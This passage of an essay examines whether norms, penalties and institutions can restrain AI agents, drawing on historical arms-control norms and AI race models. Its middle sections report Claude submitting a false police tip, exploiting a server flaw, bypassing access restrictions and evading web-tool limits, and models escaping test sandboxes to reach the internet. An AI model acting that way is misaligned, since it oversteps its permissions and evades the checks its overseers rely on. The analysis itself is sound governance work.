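4. So AI systems don't need to share human values, and developers don't need to know exactly what their systems want.

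None of the main authors defends all four steps as they stand, but each supplies part of the argument.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) defend the first two in *Societal and technological progress*. They doubt that rational, well-informed people would eventually agree on a single ethics, and they don't think societies need such agreement. Traffic laws let strangers share a road even though they are going to different places. People may obey a rule they dislike because they accept the court behind it, because the police will enforce it, because obeying suits them, or out of habit.

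However, Leibo and colleagues don't offer this as a replacement for technical alignment. They assume that developers have already done their best to align AI systems and that some misalignment remains. They ask how to stop that misalignment from causing violent social instability.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, is more concerned with the third step. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that developers shouldn't try to extract a fixed set of preferences from people or rely on a written constitution alone. What a community accepts keeps changing, as it did with mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic. She wants AI systems to be "normatively competent", meaning able to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what it allows, as people can.

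One of her examples is a robot that learns to carry boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase that later appears in its path, because its training didn't cover vases. A worker paid by the box walks around the vase, because he can imagine his boss docking his pay or his friends calling him an idiot. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot's problem as an incomplete contract. No contract or scoring procedure used in training covers every situation, but people can fill the gaps from custom and law.

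An AI system has to learn to follow a group's rules, which is a technical problem. Hadfield's laboratory puts AI agents into established groups and tests whether they learn the local rules better when they pay special attention to what the others punish. Some of the rules are deliberately silly, so an agent can't work them out from what would be useful. This is alignment research with a different target, and Hadfield describes it that way.

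### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, rely much less on the AI system itself for safety. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which spread over decades and stayed under human control. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so their main defences would be email filters, safer browsers and staff training. They think such defences, together with better-protected infrastructure, would also work against misaligned AI.

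Organisations can also limit what an AI agent can do by giving it access only to the files it needs, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Circuit breakers control trading programs from outside, so they work even if nobody understands the programs. But regulators added these curbs only after the crash, and stopping trades on an exchange is much easier than stopping an agent that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

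Narayanan and Kapoor still want technical research. They mention AI judges that check proposed actions, systems that ask a person when necessary, and simple, reliable AI systems that supervise more capable ones. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they have also co-written a paper that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. All of this falls within the half of technical alignment concerned with checking AI systems. They mainly reject the idea that training a model to behave well should be the primary defence.

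They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. One of their reasons is that organisations test a technology on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off long before it could be put in charge of a factory.

This assumes that a system behaves the same way on minor jobs as on major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models can deceive their testers, but call this an engineering problem that developers can address with the help of AI. They may be right, but solving that problem is itself technical alignment. They also expect most of the danger to come from using AI rather than from developing it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to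 their essay, calls for urgent progress on both governance and technical alignment.

### What makes a penalty work

Penalties restrain people when the enforcer can find the offender, the offender wants to avoid the penalty, and the offender can't overpower the enforcer.

| Target of the penalty | Can the enforcer find it? | Does it want to avoid the penalty? | Is the enforcer stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
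| A person | Usually | Usually | Yes, if the state works |
| An AI company | Yes, if someone traces the harm to it | Yes, until it is bankrupt | Usually |
| A present-day AI agent | Often not | Only if its training had that effect | Usually, since people can shut it down |
| A system far more capable than people | Perhaps not, if it can hide or copy itself | Unknown | Perhaps not |

Finding an offender depends on identity records that people take for granted. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that legal identity had to be invented. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames so that it could tax people. AI agents had no equivalent when Hadfield and Koh wrote. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal to give each registered agent a unique identifier. A fuller registration would record what the agent does, which data it can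 use and who is responsible for it, and would give the agent's owner some legal protection in return. The European Union requires registration only for a narrow class of high-risk systems. A register would help with ordinary commercial agents, but an agent that had escaped its owner's control could stop using its identifier.

The next problem is whom to punish. Hadfield and Koh discuss making a registered person or company liable for everything an agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for things they couldn't have foreseen, and it is hard to say what is foreseeable when an agent is told to "go make $1 million". The alternative is to let people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. Hadfield suspects that the law will eventually allow this, and stresses that this kind of legal personhood doesn't depend on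 whether AI systems have feelings.

Seizing an AI agent's assets would compensate the victim, but it would deter the agent only if the agent cared about keeping them. People already want money, freedom and the good opinion of others, whereas an AI system's motives, if it has any, come from its training. Even a system trained to avoid penalties might learn to hide violations instead of obeying the rules, since predicting what people will punish helps with both. A system can also know a norm and still break it, as the language models did when they used nuclear weapons in simulated crises.

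Penalties for companies look more promising. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They contrast this with social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused a particular harm, and where markets and regulators have restrained companies less. Harm from AI agents could be easy to attribute to a company, as with self-driving cars, or hard, as with social media.

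Even when a harm is provable, the size of the penalty matters. A company bears the expected cost of the harm it causes only if

> penalty = harm ÷ chance of getting caught

If one harmful act in 100 comes to light, the penalty must be $100 million to deter a $1 million harm, and a large AI company could pay that. No company could pay for a catastrophe that cost $100 trillion, even if it was certain to get caught. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a careless company going out of business would be little consolation if it had also brought down civilisation. They propose preventing any one company or system from becoming powerful enough to do that.

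The third condition, a stronger enforcer, is the hardest to guarantee. Leibo and colleagues give the desegregation of American schools as one example of a rule that survived without agreement. The federal government was able to enforce desegregation because it was stronger than the local opposition. Hadfield admits that societies have failed to control some very powerful corporations, which in the United States can use their legal rights to influence politics.

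A member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions would drift away from human interests once AI systems did most of the work inside them. Hadfield replied that AI systems can follow human institutions without voting, judging or sitting on juries, and suggested using juries of ordinary citizens to help decide what AI systems may do. But she thought that AI agents that run businesses might eventually need representation, and that people might then be in the minority.

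Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried because they predict that no AI system will be much more capable than people with AI assistance. If they are right, enforcers could keep up. But enforcers would depend on their own AI systems to report honestly on other ones, and could trust those systems only if someone had aligned them or found a reliable way to check them.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

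On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form to say it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

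Anthropic told the police on 7 October that one of its AI models had submitted a false homicide tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). By then 81 days had passed without the police knowing. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger at waiting months to hear.

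Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of misconduct. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal effects and attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction rather than stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

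Anthropic responded by changing Claude's training. It also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting off access is an institutional check. The change in training is technical alignment work and the closest thing to a penalty that Claude received.

It should be easy to say who was responsible, because Anthropic built the model, set the task and ran it, so no customer shares the blame. Anthropic could also have foreseen that an agent sent to random websites would find forms it shouldn't submit. Even so, a court could do little. Laws against false reports generally apply to people who know that a report is false, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about this one when Claude sent it. Any compensation would be small, because the tip wasted very little police time.

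A more ordinary case could be much harder. Suppose a small business used an agent built by one company on another company's open-weight model, and the agent sent the police a tip that accused an innocent man. He would first have to discover that an AI agent had sent the tip. He could then try to sue all three businesses, but each could blame the others.

The Philadelphia case gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since the tip did no damage even though nobody at the police website knew that an AI system had written it. But the police found out where the tip came from only because Anthropic had records, looked through them and reported what it found. A less open company might have kept quiet, although embedded evaluators could make that harder.

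### Slow institutions and fast agents

One false tip is a nuisance, but a company can run many copies of the same model. Suppose a million copies each perform 100 tasks a day, and one task in a million goes wrong in the same way. That would be 100 harmful acts a day, or 8,100 if nobody notices for 81 days. Human mistakes add up too, but Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

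An institution that polices AI agents needs automatic monitors, because there can be too many transcripts for people to read, and it needs to know how much those monitors miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes how Anthropic searched its records after cybersecurity tests had gone wrong and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet. (The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake.) One person reading a transcript a minute would have needed about 4,000 working years to do the search.

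Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have time, because businesses take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An agent that escapes from a test can also cause harm without that wait.

That essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such restrictions would probably gain only a few months before other developers caught up. They would rather spend money on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help no matter who or what caused an attack. But they admit that American governments have done little of this,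 partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. Their approach therefore also depends on institutions that don't yet exist.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments could build institutions faster by licensing private regulators to oversee AI companies. They concede that this needs new licensing systems and a new industry of regulators, and that the United States may not want to experiment while it is competing with China. They still think it is worth trying because existing methods of regulation are likely to fail.

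Some critics doubt that anyone knows how to design such institutions. In an online debate about a similar proposal, in which AI systems would follow collectively agreed norms for each role, one critic argued that social science isn't advanced enough to design them. The critic cited China, which struggled for decades to find institutions that could cope with the industrial powers of Europe, and suffered enormously in the process. Another objected that human rules would probably fail in a society of octopuses, because such rules work only among creatures with human habits and limits.

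The proposal's author replied that for some time AI systems will mostly help people in existing jobs, where laws and norms already apply, so society can adjust its rules gradually. The author admitted that this might not work if automation came suddenly. A third critic said that an AI system might obey the rules only until it was powerful enough to break them. The author answered that the proposal was mainly about which goals to give AI systems, and that making sure they really adopt those goals remains important.

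## What the cases share and how AI differs

Nobody has yet built institutions that can reliably govern AI agents, so norms on older technologies remain the best evidence of how long people can sustain restraint. The table's count of nuclear violations comes from UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of nuclear inspections at the IAEA.

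| Norm | Who had to comply | Years to form | Known breaches | Cost of one breach | How breaches came to light | What held the norm up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of nuclear weapons | A handful of governments | About 20 | None since 1945 | Up to millions of deaths | Nobody can hide a nuclear strike | Conviction, reputation, fear of retaliation, limited usefulness |
| No new nuclear powers | Most governments | 23, to the 1968 treaty | Eight cases of breaking inspection agreements | At worst, one more nuclear power | Inspections, intelligence, admissions | Little need, alliances, export controls |
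| No biological weapons | Governments that joined the treaty | 3, from Nixon's decision to the treaty | A Soviet programme of about 20 years | At least 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk, potentially far more | A defector and a new government | Little military value |
| No mirror life | A small research field | Under 2 | None | Possibly a global catastrophe | No breach so far | No practical benefit, no way to do it yet |
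| Consent in medical research | Nearly everyone who experiments on people | 27, to the first American law | Many | Up to about 100 deaths, at Tuskegee | Journal articles, a whistleblower, journalists | Grants and law |
| No gene-edited babies | Biologists and fertility clinics | 3, from CRISPR to the 2015 statement | One experiment | A lasting risk to three children | The scientist's own announcement | Immature methods, little need, criminal law |
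| Safety in American nuclear plants | 26 companies | About 9 | Several, including Davis-Besse | Possibly a meltdown | Inspectors, and luck during a repair | Peer pressure, insurance, a regulator |
| No landmines | 166 countries in 2025 | 5 | Ukraine's, plus five lawful withdrawals | Deaths and injuries, sometimes for decades | Campaigners' surveys | Little need, reputation |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | One company | Under 1 | Dropped after 29 months | Unknown | The company's announcement | The company's word |

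Most of the norms that formed within five years meant giving up something people didn't need. Anthropic's promise is the exception, since the company could have lost its place in the market by keeping it, and the promise didn't last.

None of these norms worked through conviction alone. They grew stronger after a breach only when the breach hurt a limited number of people. The two norms that guard against the worst outcomes, nuclear war and mirror life, have not been broken, partly because so few people can break them.

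Inspectors found surprisingly few of the breaches. Even the IAEA usually needs intelligence to find a secret nuclear site, and it has no spies of its own. UNIDIR points out that none of the eight offenders had brought the agency's stricter inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, into force. That may mean that strict rules deter cheats, or that cheats avoid strict rules. (Three of the cases also came to light before those rules existed.)

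### Famous norms are the ones that survived

Historians tend to write about norms that lasted, so the sample of cases is biased toward success. If Eisenhower had used atomic weapons against China in 1953, few people would now cite the nuclear taboo as a model for AI, just as few cite the 1936 limits on submarine warfare, which failed within hours of the start of the Second World War. The sample also can't include a failure that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it.

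The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. For example, nuclear bombs turned out to need materials that are hard to make, but physicists couldn't have known that before they did the research.

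The cases also somewhat understate how well norms work, because people rarely write about norms so effective that nobody is tempted to break them, such as the norm against poisoning the town's water supply. But these norms mostly forbid things people would gain nothing by doing, so they are poor comparisons for AI.

Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. The nuclear powers have together gone about 500 country-years since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. If each had a 0.6% chance of using them in any given year, there would still be roughly a one in twenty chance of a record this clean. Hatz reports a similar worry from Zaidi and Dafoe, who note that the history of nuclear control as a whole is a single case.

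### How long a norm can hold

Suppose N actors are able to break a norm, and each has the same chance p of doing so in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody breaks it for T years is

> P(the norm holds) = (1 − p)^(N × T)

| Actors | Years | Yearly chance of a breach, for each actor | Chance that the norm holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1% | 94% |
| 10 | 20 | 1% | 13% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.1% | 82% |
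| 10 | 20 | 0.026% | 95% |

An actor with a 1% chance of breaking the norm each year would break it about once a century. Three such actors can probably keep the norm for two years, but ten will probably fail to keep it for twenty. For the ten to have a 95% chance of keeping it that long, each could break it only once in about 3,900 years on average.

The nuclear record gives a rough idea of what p has been in practice. In June 2025 the IAEA had inspection agreements with 191 states. If all of them had been under inspection for the fifty years before UNIDIR counted its eight cases, the rate would be 0.08% a year. Many joined later, so the true figure is probably nearer 0.1%. That is still about four times too high for ten actors over twenty years, and it counts only the cheats who got caught. (Some of the eight cases were much less serious than others.)

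But the average state had no use for a bomb, so it is a poor comparison for an AI company. The eight countries that McNamara listed in 1963 are closer, because they had both the ability and a motive. Half of them built weapons within about twenty years, a rate of 3.4% a year. At that rate, the chance that ten actors would all hold back for twenty years is about one in a thousand. Most of the countries on the list hadn't promised anything in 1963, so 3.4% is too pessimistic for a norm backed by a treaty. Still, the range from 0.1% to 3.4% shows that the risk depends heavily on whether the actors want what the norm forbids.

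*State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow, 2014) argues that governments keep many agreements only as long as enough others do. The people in Granovetter's crowd have similar thresholds, but governments have to guess how many others are complying. Kaplow found strong support for this argument in violations of the nuclear non-proliferation rules, so one breach makes the next more likely.

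If the first breach is a catastrophe, this contagion doesn't matter, because the formula covers only whether anyone breaks the norm at all. Suspicion matters more, because a company that thinks a rival is secretly training a forbidden model may start its own, even if the rival is innocent.

Shared habits can help, though. Suppose a norm is equally likely to be strong, with p at 0.1%, or weak, with p at 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but ten actors now have a 42% chance of keeping the norm for twenty years, rather than 13%. When actors share a culture, their breaches tend to cluster, which makes it more likely that no breach happens at all. The formula therefore underestimates the chance of keeping the norm if members of a profession do share a culture.

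This estimate is too optimistic if more actors become able to break the norm every year. If three actors each have a 1% chance of breaking it in any year, there is an 86% chance that none does so in five years. If the number of actors doubles each year, from 3 in the first year to 48 in the fifth, that chance drops to 39%.

### Why better values can't reach everyone

People who want to change values are in effect trying to lower p. Bostrom thinks this would achieve little against a technology that almost anybody could use to cause mass destruction. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. If a single attacker is enough, a campaign for better values would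 make no difference even if it won over half of them.

Bostrom estimates that halving this group would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the group prevents the disaster only if the number needed falls between the group's new size and its old one, a gap of 0.3 powers of ten. That gap is 10% of the range if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, and 5% if it covers six.

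The breach formula gives a similar result. If p falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a breach by three actors over two years falls by almost half, from 5.9% to 3.0%. For ten actors over twenty years it falls only from 87% to 63%, and with a thousand actors it stays at practically 100%.

Profit causes a different problem because it tempts ordinary people too. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a certain share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. If people became twice as altruistic, so that they could resist saving 2% of their income instead of 1%, that would help only if the action saved them between 1% and 2%.

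He is more hopeful when few actors have the dangerous ability. Making a few powerful states more peaceful would help a lot, and so would screening the staff of the few laboratories able to use a new biological technique. That could allow several years to find a more lasting solution. Frontier AI in 2026 is closer to this situation than to the story of the glass and the battery, so norms could do more about it now than later.

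However, a developer who wrongly believes that an AI system is safe can do as much damage as one who wants a catastrophe, and such optimists are far more common than people who want to end the world. Optimists are at least open to evidence, so better ways of checking AI systems might change the mind of a developer who would ignore any amount of disapproval.

Bostrom's general solution is much stronger policing and global governance, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and leaves others to weigh the drawbacks of surveillance.

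### A model of an AI race

The breach formula doesn't explain why anyone would be tempted. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of that temptation. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

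A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on enmity, which runs from 0, where a rival's success is as good as the team's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. A can afford a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If B lets A win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is just as good. If A were any more careful than this, B would cut corners and overtake it. In general,

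> the leader's safety = its lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 1, A has to lower its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster goes from 40% to 70%. A small lead has the same effect as strong enmity, which is worrying when the leading companies are only a few months apart.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster, from the report's formulas, when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

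| What teams know about capability | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Adding teams makes every case in the table worse. The model does have an exception when teams know only their own capability and differ a lot in it, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, desperate one wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites recent work with a similar result, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

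A change of culture can lower enmity. Companies might trust each other more, test each other's models, share discoveries or merge their projects. Alignment research can make safety cheaper. In the original model, a unit of safety always costs a unit of speed, but it's easy to let that price vary. For two teams that know each other's capability, the formula then simplifies to

> r = enmity × price of safety ÷ spread in capability
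>
> P(disaster) = r − r²/3

as long as r is no more than 1. Starting from r = 1, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. Research that halves the price of safety does exactly the same, and the two together bring it down to 23%.

This apparently strong case for treating culture and alignment research as interchangeable depends on the model's generous assumption that any team can have complete safety if it is willing to go slowly enough. If the best known methods reached a safety level of only 0.8, the chance of disaster would be at least 20% however friendly the teams were, and only research could lower that minimum.

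Moral concern can also increase enmity between developers. A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless will see their success as a disaster and cut more corners to beat them. A culture in which each company trusts only itself may be worse than one in which nobody cares much who wins.

### Trust, secrecy and the urge to race

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about capability, including their own. But a later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), points out that rivals who learn each other's capability may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and drop their precautions. It finds public information less risky than private information unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

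Two recent models let firms respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from a remark by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he said "I think so", and Amodei agreed. In one version of their model, each firm would rather stop if its rival stops, but fears that its rival may never stop. When trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, even if each would in fact stop if the other did. When trust is high, they very probably stop.

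Faster detection doesn't always help in this model. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait and stop second. When trust is moderate, somewhat better monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have worked, while much better monitoring makes it workable again.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down, or "pace", without government involvement. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the danger grows as capabilities run ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, but pacing is. In between, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, which a norm can change. Any concern for the rest of society would make pacing easier still.

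Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a bigger lead before its rival notices. Alignment research favours pacing by speeding up safety progress, but in the version of the model where danger rises in a straight line, racing can remain stable even if safety advances at nearly the maximum speed of capabilities. Making AI less dangerous can even encourage racing, since the firms have less to fear. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between countries, similarly finds that when countries are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can lead them to take more risks, which may cancel the benefit. So technical progress may need to come with norms that keep developers from using all of it to go faster.

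There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' behaviour depended on what their opponent did, their position in the race and how the first round had gone. These results came from exploratory analysis, the races were short, and the risks were to the players themselves rather than to everyone.

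### What makes AI a harder case

Of the norms in the first table, only the promise to pause asked anyone to give up the core of a large and growing business. Ending the slave trade also required this, and it took eighty years and naval enforcement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also hurts alignment research, because it leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability and draws people and computing power away from safety work.

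Building AI of a given capability is also getting cheaper. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, it would need about 400 in five years at the slowest of these rates, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. The cost of enriching uranium never fell nearly this fast. The falling cost of AI is the main reason to expect the number of actors in the breach formula to grow.

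It's also hard to tell when someone has broken an AI norm. The best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a company that promised to delete a dangerous model couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy. Chips don't give off radiation that inspectors could detect, and smuggled ones may leave no records. Secrecy also wouldn't preserve a careful developer's lead for long. Hatz describes a study of the Manhattan Project in which Toby Ord concludes that even with that level of security, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

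Breaches of care norms are even easier to hide, because they look like ordinary work. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes a study of more than 500 disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger, in which people had signs of danger but suppressed them because of fear of blame or pressure for profit. The study's sample contains only disasters, so it can't show how often concealment ends harmlessly. AI companies have the same motives to hide bad news, and they also fear that sharing it would help a competitor.

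Governments agreed that the atomic bomb was dangerous after they had seen Hiroshima, and Hatz notes there is no comparable agreement about AI. For a few years after 1944, the great powers seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, such as the Baruch Plan. An AI disaster might make governments similarly willing to consider such ideas, if it were small enough to recover from.

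The most basic difference is that norms bind the people who build an AI system, not the system itself. In the historical cases, people broke a norm by doing something it forbade, and others could in principle have talked them out of it. But an AI company could follow every rule of its profession and still produce a misaligned system by mistake, because nobody knew how to prevent it. Disapproval or penalties would restrain that system only if its training had made it respond to them. A dangerous microbe doesn't follow norms either, but microbiologists know how to contain it, and it doesn't look for ways around the rules, as a misaligned AI system might.

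### What makes restraint easier

AI also has some advantages over the older cases. Only a few companies can build the most capable systems, and they need enormous computing sites. According to Barnett, a fairly small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, and a handful of factories make virtually all the best chips. Few researchers can improve on the most advanced systems, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed.

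AI researchers are unlike the people Bostrom worries about most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that most AI researchers want to be law-abiding and keep their jobs, so putting dangerous research outside accepted norms would probably have a real effect. This argument is weaker when a government makes the forbidden work a respectable job, as the Soviet government did for its biologists.

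Training is much easier to police than use, because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to cap the size of training runs, gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they leave the factory. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's argument that checking compliance could be manageable if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

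Much of this advantage is temporary. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Barnett thinks a cap lasting more than a few months would also need limits on AI research, since algorithms would keep improving and developers could learn to spread training across many small sites. If governments refuse inspections, Barnett thinks that can be reversed, but that progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. Since nobody may be able to tell when the last chance has passed, Barnett recommends setting up the monitoring before governments decide whether to use it.
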